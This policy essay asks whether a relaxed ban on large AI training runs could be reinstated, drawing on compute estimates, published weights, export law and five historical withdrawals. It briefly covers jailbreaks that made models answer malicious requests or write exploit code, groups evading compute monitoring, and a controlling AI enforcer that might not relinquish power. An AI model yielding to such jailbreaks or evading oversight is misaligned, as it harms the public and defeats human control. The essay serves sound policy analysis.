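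The draft would also let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI chip from Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves half of that, sixteen chips need about a week for 10^22 operations, two years for 10^24 and two centuries for 10^26. (In 16-bit arithmetic these times roughly double.) The last column of the table applies this to a state that restores its ban after two years:

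| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough | Time on 16 H100s, two years after lifting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 9.8 | 19.6 | 77 years |
| Threefold (MIRI's draft) | 4.2 | 8.4 | 22 years |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2 years |
| Sixtyfold (MIRI's catch-up estimate) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 20 days |

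At threefold progress, a group hiding sixteen chips is no threat after two years, and the state can restore its ban with some confidence. At tenfold progress, training the capability takes just under the 10^24 limit, so the old ban no longer covers it, and a patient group could train it unmonitored in another two years. At sixtyfold progress, the second ban is nearly useless against anyone with half a million dollars.

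A group could also link several small sites. If ten sites of sixteen chips each worked together without losing efficiency, they could finish a training run that would take one site two years in about ten weeks. They would lose some efficiency in practice, but companies keep publishing better methods for training across distant computers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments could respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each of these measures would make the ban more intrusive, and a competent group might still evade the traffic checks.

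There is a good argument that the table overstates how much small clusters gain from better algorithms. An earlier estimate found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period one at a time and surveyed the literature on the rest. At small scales they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the remaining gain appears only in large training runs. If that is right, sixteen hidden chips benefit far less from new methods than a giant data centre does. A ban on large runs might even slow the measured progress, since the paper suggests that efficiency has risen mainly because computing budgets have. But the study covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and stops in 2023, so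 it omits many of the later techniques that the catch-up estimate includes.

### Why research during a relaxation shortens the window

If the tenfold figure is right and the state bans large training runs again after two years, the capability will by then take only 10^24 operations, down from 10^26. The requirement would not rise again even if all research stopped on the day of the second ban, because the people who found the better methods would still know them.

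Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, sorts fifteen ways of losing control over AI by how hard they are to reverse. Lobbying by AI companies and a state's refusal to accept inspections count as reversible. Chips that have spread too widely to track are difficult to recover. The worst category, "almost impossible", includes algorithmic progress and the development or release of a dangerous model.

Research is also likely to continue after the second ban, since a rule against large runs leaves small experiments legal. Progress can be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A comparable discovery could suddenly make a restored limit too high.

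For this reason MIRI's draft restricts some research as well as training, although MIRI says banning research is normally a bad idea. MIRI thinks the restriction is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. When a ban is relaxed, more people learn these skills, and some of them will move to countries that don't cooperate. Tracking researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research, because a ban on training doesn't stop anyone from using chips to run those systems.

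A state would have trouble telling how much of its window was left. According to Barnett, nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or how to tell whether a model can speed up AI research enough to be dangerous, so governments may pass the point of no return before they realize it. Barnett concludes that they should act early. That advice suits an institute that wants a halt, and the argument on its own would apply to any relaxation at any time. But the uncertainty is real, since the table's estimates for the same milestone range from one year away to ten.

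### Why published weights remove the training barrier

These calculations apply to people who have to train the model themselves. If the weights have been published, others can use them and skip training. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s hold 1.28 terabytes in memory, so a group could run such a model on the hardware that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Kimi K3, the biggest recent release, is a borderline case. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published it in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so its users would need a slightly larger server or heavier compression. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score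 drops by a factor of five to ten each year.

For published weights, then, the window closes within hours of release. A state has to detect the danger, decide and act before publication.

Keeping a model's weights private makes a second ban much easier to enforce, but it does not fully restore the conditions of the first. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model, never releases it, and deletes it on government orders. Other governments have no good way to confirm the deletion. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions, and the developer may want to keep one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a rival government does not believe the model is gone, it has a reason to build its own.

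### What a partial second ban can reach

A government that can't recover the weights can still regulate the businesses around them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. There are four obvious ones:

- **Hosting.** Most companies do not own servers that can run a model the size of Kimi K3. They rent access from cloud providers, which a government can find and fine.
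- **Business use.** Firms with auditors and government contracts will drop a model if the rules say so. Hobbyists and criminals probably won't.
- **Chips.** Developers need a steady supply to train successors.
- **New releases.** A state can stop companies under its own jurisdiction from publishing the next model, though it has less influence on foreign ones.

In 2026 the United States debated restricting Chinese open-weight models, which American companies had adopted because they were cheap and nearly as good as domestic ones. According to Axios, officials had earlier considered four measures: a trade blacklisting of several Chinese laboratories, a security advisory, an order making American hosts liable for breaches, and supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. None was a plain ban on possession. The idea of restrictions revived after Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks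 at a much lower price than comparable models. By then, some of the officials who had opposed restrictions had left.

The case for restrictions was partly about security. Officials worried about hidden backdoors and about models that comply with almost any request. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) described a test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests after testers applied a jailbreak, a trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. That result covers only the DeepSeek versions tested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also made a trade argument, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes the warning and argues against him.

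Opponents suspected that the security argument was helping particular companies. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models* relayed a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed an industry letter on open-weight models. Truth on the Market treats cheap open models as ordinary competition and reasons that if customers switch to them, the more expensive models were not worth the premium.

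Others objected to the form of the ban more than to its purpose. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it enters the market. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* likewise calls for developers to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Another article in Just Security warns against shutting down American open-weight development, because most universities, startups and governments cannot build a leading model themselves and would build on Chinese models instead.

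Downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

Washington ended up with partial measures. Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not blacklisted the Chinese open-weight developers. It relied on procurement bans and support for American competitors, while companies added technical defences against distillation. In November the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to Chinese companies, and to restore some earlier licence requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported that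 these pressures threatened the methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

If that is right, the measures may well delay Kimi K3's successors, but they do nothing about the copies people already have. Whether this is good enough depends on the danger. Controls on hosting and business use deal with most of the risk that thousands of businesses will send sensitive data through an insecure model, but they do much less to stop a few determined attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 for each affected release. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, so an old model gradually becomes less useful for such attacks. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

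### What the law says about published material

US export law already exempts published technology, which the government can't take back. The Export Administration Regulations count technology as published when it has been made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. In January 2025 the Commerce Department wrote a rule to control the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the exemption, quotes the department's reasoning that the economic and social benefits of publishing without an export license "currently outweigh the risks". The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the general exemption for published technology is older and does not depend on it.

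Under the exemption, a company that gives its weights to everyone can fall outside the regulations, while one that keeps its model on its own computers may need a licence to serve foreign customers, as Anthropic found when a June 2026 order led it to disable two models worldwide. The word "currently" suggests that the department might change its mind. A new rule could require a licence before publication, but earlier releases would remain public.

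The US rules on state secrets deal with the same problem more directly. Under section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an agency can reclassify a document that the government has declassified and released only if it can reasonably recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. The head of the agency must also approve the step in writing, document by document, on the ground that it would prevent significant damage to national security. An agency therefore can't reclassify information that it can't reasonably recover, however serious the danger.

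No such test applies to AI models, but borrowing it would be sensible. Weights downloaded a million times would fail, but weights that a developer shared with five partners might pass, since officials could visit all five. They would still struggle to prove that nobody had made another copy.

Free speech is a further constraint in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. Two federal appeals courts treated source code as protected speech, though one later withdrew its opinion. A court could plausibly decide either way on model weights, because programmers read source code to learn from it but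 nobody can read a trillion weights like that.

This matters for the recall window because American courts are most suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, and an order covering weights can fully work only before they are published. Punishing a developer afterwards is easier to defend in court and may deter the next one, but the files stay public. Safeguards such as prompt review by a judge also lengthen a state's decision, which is a reason to settle the procedure before lifting a ban.

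### A much stronger enforcer

An enforcer far more capable than an ordinary government with inspectors and courts could keep a second ban enforceable for longer. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers what would happen if someone discovered a technology that let small groups cause mass destruction. One possible defence is policing so thorough that it stops nearly everyone in time. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software screens the recordings, and human officers respond to anything suspicious. He presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyranny.

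In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, for a limited period while people worked out how to proceed, and then give up its control.

Such an enforcer would change most of the terms in the inequality. It could detect a forbidden project in hours and stop it almost at once. It could also make a ban on published weights enforceable again, since weights do nothing until someone runs them. If the enforcer could see what every computer was running, it would not have to find every copy. Without such an enforcer, the remaining options against a dangerous model that spreads by itself are desperate. Barnett cites a RAND report on shutting down the global internet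 or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and adds that even these might fail.

This would require surveillance of all computing, including personal computers, and probably of the people who use them, because someone could run a model on a machine with no network connection. Scher and colleagues, who favour very strict controls on data centres, doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable. Goertzel's version also requires an AI system that is smarter than people and polices the whole world. Such a system is close to what the current proposals would ban, so building it would itself relax the ban. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, or if the people in charge of it refused to give it up, nobody could impose a second ban.

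## Five cases in which a permission was granted and later withdrawn

No government has had an enforcer like that, but governments have withdrawn many permissions with ordinary inspectors, courts and budgets. Five examples are nuclear fuel reprocessing, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, files for 3D-printed guns, relief from sanctions on Iran, and Makena, a drug against premature birth. The useful questions about each are what the authorities permitted, what spread before they withdrew permission, what they hoped the withdrawal would stop, and how much it did stop.

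### Nuclear fuel reprocessing

A reactor turns part of its uranium fuel into plutonium. In reprocessing, chemists dissolve the used fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb. The United States at first tried to keep such methods to itself, and a 1946 law forbade almost all exchange of nuclear information with other countries. President Eisenhower reversed this policy in December 1953 in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, and Congress loosened the law the following year.

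The largest release came at a conference in Geneva in August 1955. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear sites, counts 1,067 papers from 38 governments. American and French scientists explained how to separate plutonium, including the solvent process that later became standard. *Industrial Use of Atom*, a newspaper report from the opening days, says the American delegation startled the conference by handing over eight volumes of reactor blueprints and data. They went to the conference's president, Homi Bhabha, who also ran India's nuclear programme.

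Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology as a tool of American foreign policy, meant to win hearts and minds early in the Cold War. The United States also offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries. Some US officials foresaw that the main danger would be the spread of reactors and plutonium separation, more than the nuclear material the United States handed out.

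Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. American laboratories trained Indian scientists, and an American company helped design a reprocessing plant near Bombay, which opened in 1964. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor. An Arms Control Association retrospective on Atoms for Peace reports that Israel and Pakistan also diverted American assistance to military use. According to the retrospective, critics are right that the policy accelerated the spread of weapons, but their verdict is somewhat incomplete. Some of the knowledge would have spread anyway, since France had developed reprocessing largely on its own.

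After the Indian test, the main exporting countries began meeting in London and formed what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978 as INFCIRC/254, ask members to use restraint in exporting reprocessing and enrichment plants, the technology for them, and material usable in weapons. The suppliers concentrated on plants that other countries had not yet bought and made no attempt to recall the Geneva papers.

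This stopped some sales. In 1976, under heavy American pressure, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, and France dropped a similar deal with Pakistan in 1978. Commercial interests made this harder for the French government. According to a Wilson Center publication, the government kept the Pakistani decision quiet because it feared a backlash at home. After India's test, France's atomic energy commission had sent its Indian counterpart a congratulatory telegram, while the foreign ministry began renegotiating its contracts with India.

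The controls affected India much less, which kept its plant, reactor and chemists, and tested more weapons in 1998. Pakistan switched to enriching uranium, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It eventually produced plutonium for weapons too, about twenty years after France cancelled the sale. The cancelled sale explains only part of that delay, because Pakistan also had to build a suitable reactor.

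### Risky pathogen research in the United States

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, usually to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. The US government had funded such work for years by 2012, when two groups published papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Federal laboratories then had a series of accidents with pathogens.

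On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause such experiments voluntarily (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials expected to finish a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three.

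The pause was also narrower than it looked. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* cites the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder, as saying that the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions.

But the pause did stop specific experiments. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the 2012 studies, spent part of the pause identifying changes that help bird flu viruses copy themselves in mammalian cells, using a method without live virus. He planned to test those changes on the virus itself once the pause ended, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. His team had kept its skills, so it was ready to resume.

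NIH restored the permission on 19 December 2017. Its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with a requirement to review experiments that could create an enhanced pandemic pathogen before deciding whether to fund them. Tom Inglesby, then director of a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see whether the review worked before the moratorium ended. Michael Osterholm, CIDRAP's director, worried that the rules did not settle how to publish dangerous results, and did not want the public to have a blueprint for making Ebola spread through the air.

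ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies, lists only four projects that reached the review while the 2017 framework was in force. Two of these had received funding before 2014. When the pause began, the funders redirected that money to safer work within the same grants, and both projects resumed their original research in 2019. The government could withdraw and restore permission for these two projects almost at will because it funded them.

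The US government withdrew the permission a second time on 5 May 2025, when President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. Universities had been preparing for a different policy, due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

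The second ban covered much more than the 2014 pause. NIH suspended over 40 awards, and an NIH official flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended awards that concerned tuberculosis, a disease the 2014 pause did not cover.

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), arrived after 441 days. Dated 20 July, it applies to every kind of biological agent. It bars federal money for experiments that could seriously harm society and have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, and the return of an extinct pathogen. An independent body reviews borderline projects, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.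 The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the review. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start.

These rules all work through federal funding, and the policy states in a footnote that only new legislation could stop everyone in the United States from doing such research. In 2025 the White House asked for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, but more than a year later the policy left the subject to a working group. Universities with federal life-science funding must now report their privately funded projects of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow similar rules. It also permits purely computational research, including software for designing new biological agents,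 unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

Withdrawing money can therefore stop a large share of academic work within weeks. It doesn't affect papers already in print, and laboratories abroad can continue with money from elsewhere. It also stops useful research. In a statement that CIDRAP quoted, the American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the policy's broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Outsiders have trouble judging either the risks or the benefits of this research. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit for Congress, urged the health department to publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks.

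### Files for 3D-printed guns

At first, permission in this case meant only that no order prohibited publication. On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by the law student Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic parts. Three days later the State Department demanded that the group take them down, along with nine other files for gun components. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the department considered the files technical data on weapons, which anyone posting them online might be exporting without a licence.

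Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the Liberator more than 100,000 times in two days. Popular Science (2013) reported that many of the downloads went through Mega, a file-hosting service in New Zealand, and that copies were also on the file-sharing site Pirate Bay. In its letter, the department had called for the data to be removed from public access altogether. Wilson told Forbes, in remarks that Motherboard repeated, that this "might be an impossible standard".

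Wilson sued in 2015, and in June 2018 the State Department settled. It agreed to let the group publish the files and paid almost $40,000 of the group's legal costs. The files went back online on 27 July. On 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states. Wilson then began selling the files to American customers by post, because the court's order concerned publication on the internet.

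The government later wrote the restriction into a regulation. In 2020 it moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, and an appeals court let the change take full effect in 2021. Commerce normally exempts published information from its controls, but it made an exception for gun files. Posting a file online now requires a licence if the file is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and would produce a gun's frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the firearm. This is a working precedent for controlling material that people want to publish, and Commerce could write a similar exception for model weights. However, the rule mainly restrains publishers who use their own names and can be found, and the 2013 files are still in circulation.

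Regulators have since turned to things that people have to buy. A 2022 federal rule treats many kits for building guns at home as firearms, so sellers need licences and must put serial numbers on the parts and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Kits are easier to regulate than files because a company has to make, store and ship each one.

Some states are now trying to control the printers. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a New York law that could require new printers to include technology that stops them from making gun parts. California passed its own version in October. In 2017 police told federal authorities of roughly 1,600 privately made guns that they had recovered in crimes, and by 2023 the yearly figure was almost 27,500. Nobody knows how many of these were 3D-printed, and police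 may also have become better at reporting them.

The printer laws come after 3D printers have already spread. An industry association told Lieb that the number worldwide had grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. California's law exempts existing machines, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, and its main requirement cannot start until ASTM, a technical standards organisation, has acted. It is also unclear whether the blocking would work. Software can recognise particular shapes, but Stevenson (2026), in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, argues that there are countless ways to get around such detection. Software that blocks too much would stop people from printing ordinary machine parts.

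### Sanctions on Iran and the snapback mechanism

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers contained the most carefully designed recall of the five. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Western governments worried that Iran might cheat and that Russia or China would then veto new sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 therefore set out a procedure for bringing back the old ones, called snapback:

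1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of significant non-performance by another party.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it passes no such resolution, the earlier sanctions apply again.

A veto normally blocks sanctions, but here the Council votes on whether to continue the relief, so any one of the five permanent members can ensure that the sanctions return. MIRI's draft AI agreement has the opposite default, because once its members have raised a training limit, a single veto can keep the higher limit in place.

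Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism on 28 August 2025. They cited clear and deliberate violations and, according to Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, sites of concern that inspectors could no longer monitor. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, cooperated with inspectors and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to continue the sanctions relief. All provisions of six earlier resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to a UN note reproduced in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025).

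As a legal device, snapback worked as designed, restoring the sanctions in 30 days. It still had weak points. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger it after leaving the deal, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. The power was also due to expire in October 2025, so the Europeans used it with less than two months to spare. Sanctions also still depend on governments to enforce them. The United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)* records the debate just before the sanctions returned, in which one supporter of the sanctions told the Council that the UN Charter obliged every member state to comply fully. Russia and China rejected the whole procedure as invalid.

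Snapback could not restore Iran's nuclear programme to its former state. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. It installed advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium several times faster than the old model the deal had allowed for production. In April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's cap of 3.67%. Reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to get to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb had fallen from about twelve months in 2018 to about twelve days.

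Some of this is physical and can be destroyed, at least in principle. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025. Soon afterwards, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told CBS that Iran could have centrifuges running again within months, and added, "You cannot undo the knowledge that you have." Iranian engineers had gained tacit knowledge from years of building and running advanced centrifuges, and neither sanctions nor bombs could quickly remove it.

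Unusually, Iran gained most of this experience after the United States withdrew its side of the bargain, so the withdrawal helped cause the spread. The same thing nearly happened again in 2025, when Iran responded to the returning sanctions by moving to suspend a new arrangement with the inspectors. If a relaxation is part of a deal, the other side will probably stop keeping its promises once the permission is gone. A state that plans to withdraw such a permission has to account for the loss of inspections.

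### Makena

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally approves a drug only after trials show that it helps patients. In 1992 it created a faster route, accelerated approval, for serious conditions that lack good treatments. A company can sell the drug once trials show an effect on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, but the company is entitled to a hearing first.

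The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection, on 3 February 2011. In a trial of 463 pregnant women who had already had a premature birth, 37% of those who took the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA accepted the reduction in early births as a surrogate for healthier babies and required a larger trial to check whether the drug improved babies' health.

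The larger trial enrolled 1,708 women and reported its results in 2019. It found essentially no effect. About 11% of women in both groups gave birth before 35 weeks, and serious complications in newborns were about equally common. From that point the withdrawal went slowly:

- In October 2019 an advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal.
- In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre formally proposed it, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing.
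- In October 2022 the hearing took place, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.
- On 6 April 2023 the FDA's leadership withdrew the approval.

The manufacturer argued that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the drug might still help high-risk American patients. That was a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody had good evidence for it, and the company kept selling the drug during the dispute. It later offered to stop but asked for time to let current patients finish treatment. The FDA refused and immediately withdrew approval of the drug and its generic versions. In December 2022, Congress had shortened the withdrawal procedure and let the FDA require companies to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval.

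After the decision, no company could lawfully ship the drug. Clinics could use up or throw away their remaining stock, but nobody could copy a vial. So the recall was nearly complete, even though it came four years after the bad news.

The licensed manufacturers were only part of the reason the withdrawal worked. The active ingredient dates from the 1950s, and before 2011 pharmacies mixed their own versions for around $15 a dose, while Makena's first list price was $1,500. Knowledge of how to make the drug had therefore spread long before the withdrawal, and an underground supply would have been easy to set up. But hardly anyone had a reason to do it, because a doctor gains nothing by prescribing a drug that has failed its main trial, and insurers would not have wanted to pay for it.

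### Comparing the cases

| Case | Permission | Withdrawal | What the withdrawal reached | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reprocessing | 1953–1955 | 1974–1978 | Sales of new plants | Published methods, India's existing plant and staff |
| Pathogen research | 2017 | 2025 | Federally funded experiments | Published results, other funders, most computational work |
| Gun files | None needed in 2013; settlement in 2018 | 2013, and again from 2018 | The publisher's own website | Copies that others had saved |
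| Iran | 2015 | 2018 (US), 2025 (UN) | The legal relief from sanctions | Centrifuge skills, states that reject the sanctions |
| Makena | 2011 | 2023 | Nearly all supply | Stock already in clinics |

Withdrawing a permission worked best where people depended on a few suppliers to keep providing what they wanted. Licensed manufacturers made Makena, a handful of countries exported reprocessing plants, and one government provided most of the money for academic virology. Scarce materials also helped, since a country that understands reprocessing still needs a reactor and fuel. In every case where information had spread, the authorities either failed to get it back or did not try.

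The speed of the withdrawal mattered less than one might expect. The State Department sent its letter about the Liberator three days after publication, the fastest response of the five and the least effective. Makena's recall was the slowest and the most complete. A fast procedure such as snapback is still useful, but only for things the authorities can still reach when it ends. The comparison is discouraging for AI models, because open developers tend to match a closed model within three to ten months, and only the gun order, snapback and the first suspensions of pathogen research were faster than that.

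These five cases can't show how often withdrawing a permission succeeds, because they are not a random sample. Each is well known partly because its outcome was clear, and less prominent withdrawals may look different. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to who controls supply, most seriously in demand. Many people wanted printable guns and several states wanted nuclear weapons, but few people wanted Makena after 2019. The history of drug prohibition suggests that the FDA would have had a much harder time withdrawing Makena if the drug had been addictive.

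Comparisons within a single case are more convincing, because the technology, the government and the demand stay roughly the same. After 1974 the suppliers could stop sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but could not take away India's knowledge of the chemistry. American regulators could put gun kits under licence but could not retrieve the Liberator's design files. The Security Council restored six resolutions on Iran in a month but could not remove what the engineers had learned. The three contrasts agree with each other and with what is known about how each kind of thing spreads, so they support the general pattern fairly well. They are much less useful for predicting how long a particular delay will last, since Pakistan's lasted around twenty years and there was none for the Liberator.

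## Staging by access: keeping the model on controlled computers

An AI company can make its customers depend on it, much as patients depended on Makena's manufacturers, by keeping a model's weights and selling only the answers. This is hosted access, and it works roughly like this:

1. The company stores the weights on its own computers or on a cloud provider's.
2. A customer opens an account. For an ordinary model a payment card may be enough, but for the most dangerous ones the company checks who the customer is and why they need it.
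3. The customer sends a request over the internet. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the request and the answer, and can block either.
4. The company returns the answer and keeps a record of the exchange for some time.
5. To withdraw the model, the company stops accepting requests for it. The customer never had a copy, so any software that relied on the model stops getting answers.

The records help a company notice misuse that a single request would not reveal. For example, a question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or from someone trying to fix it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes reviewing a flagged account's other conversations for signs of persistent malicious behaviour.

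OpenAI tried an earlier kind of staging in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. It could have stopped after any release, but the sizes already published would have stayed in circulation. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane named the alternative *structured access*, in which a developer controls how people interact with a model instead of handing it over.

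### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic let only a small group of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to defend their software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

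Amazon researchers then found a way of phrasing requests that got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide the same day. Its older models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

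The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic called the bypass narrow and complained that the letter gave no specific details. Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* relays White House adviser David Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, and adds that nothing public shows who was right. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order withdrew a capability that people could easily get elsewhere.

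Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reported complaints that the returned model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

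This recall of access worked about as well as anyone could hope. Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out within hours. Customer protests had brought back GPT-4o in about a day, but Anthropic, which wanted to restore the model, had to wait almost three weeks for the government.

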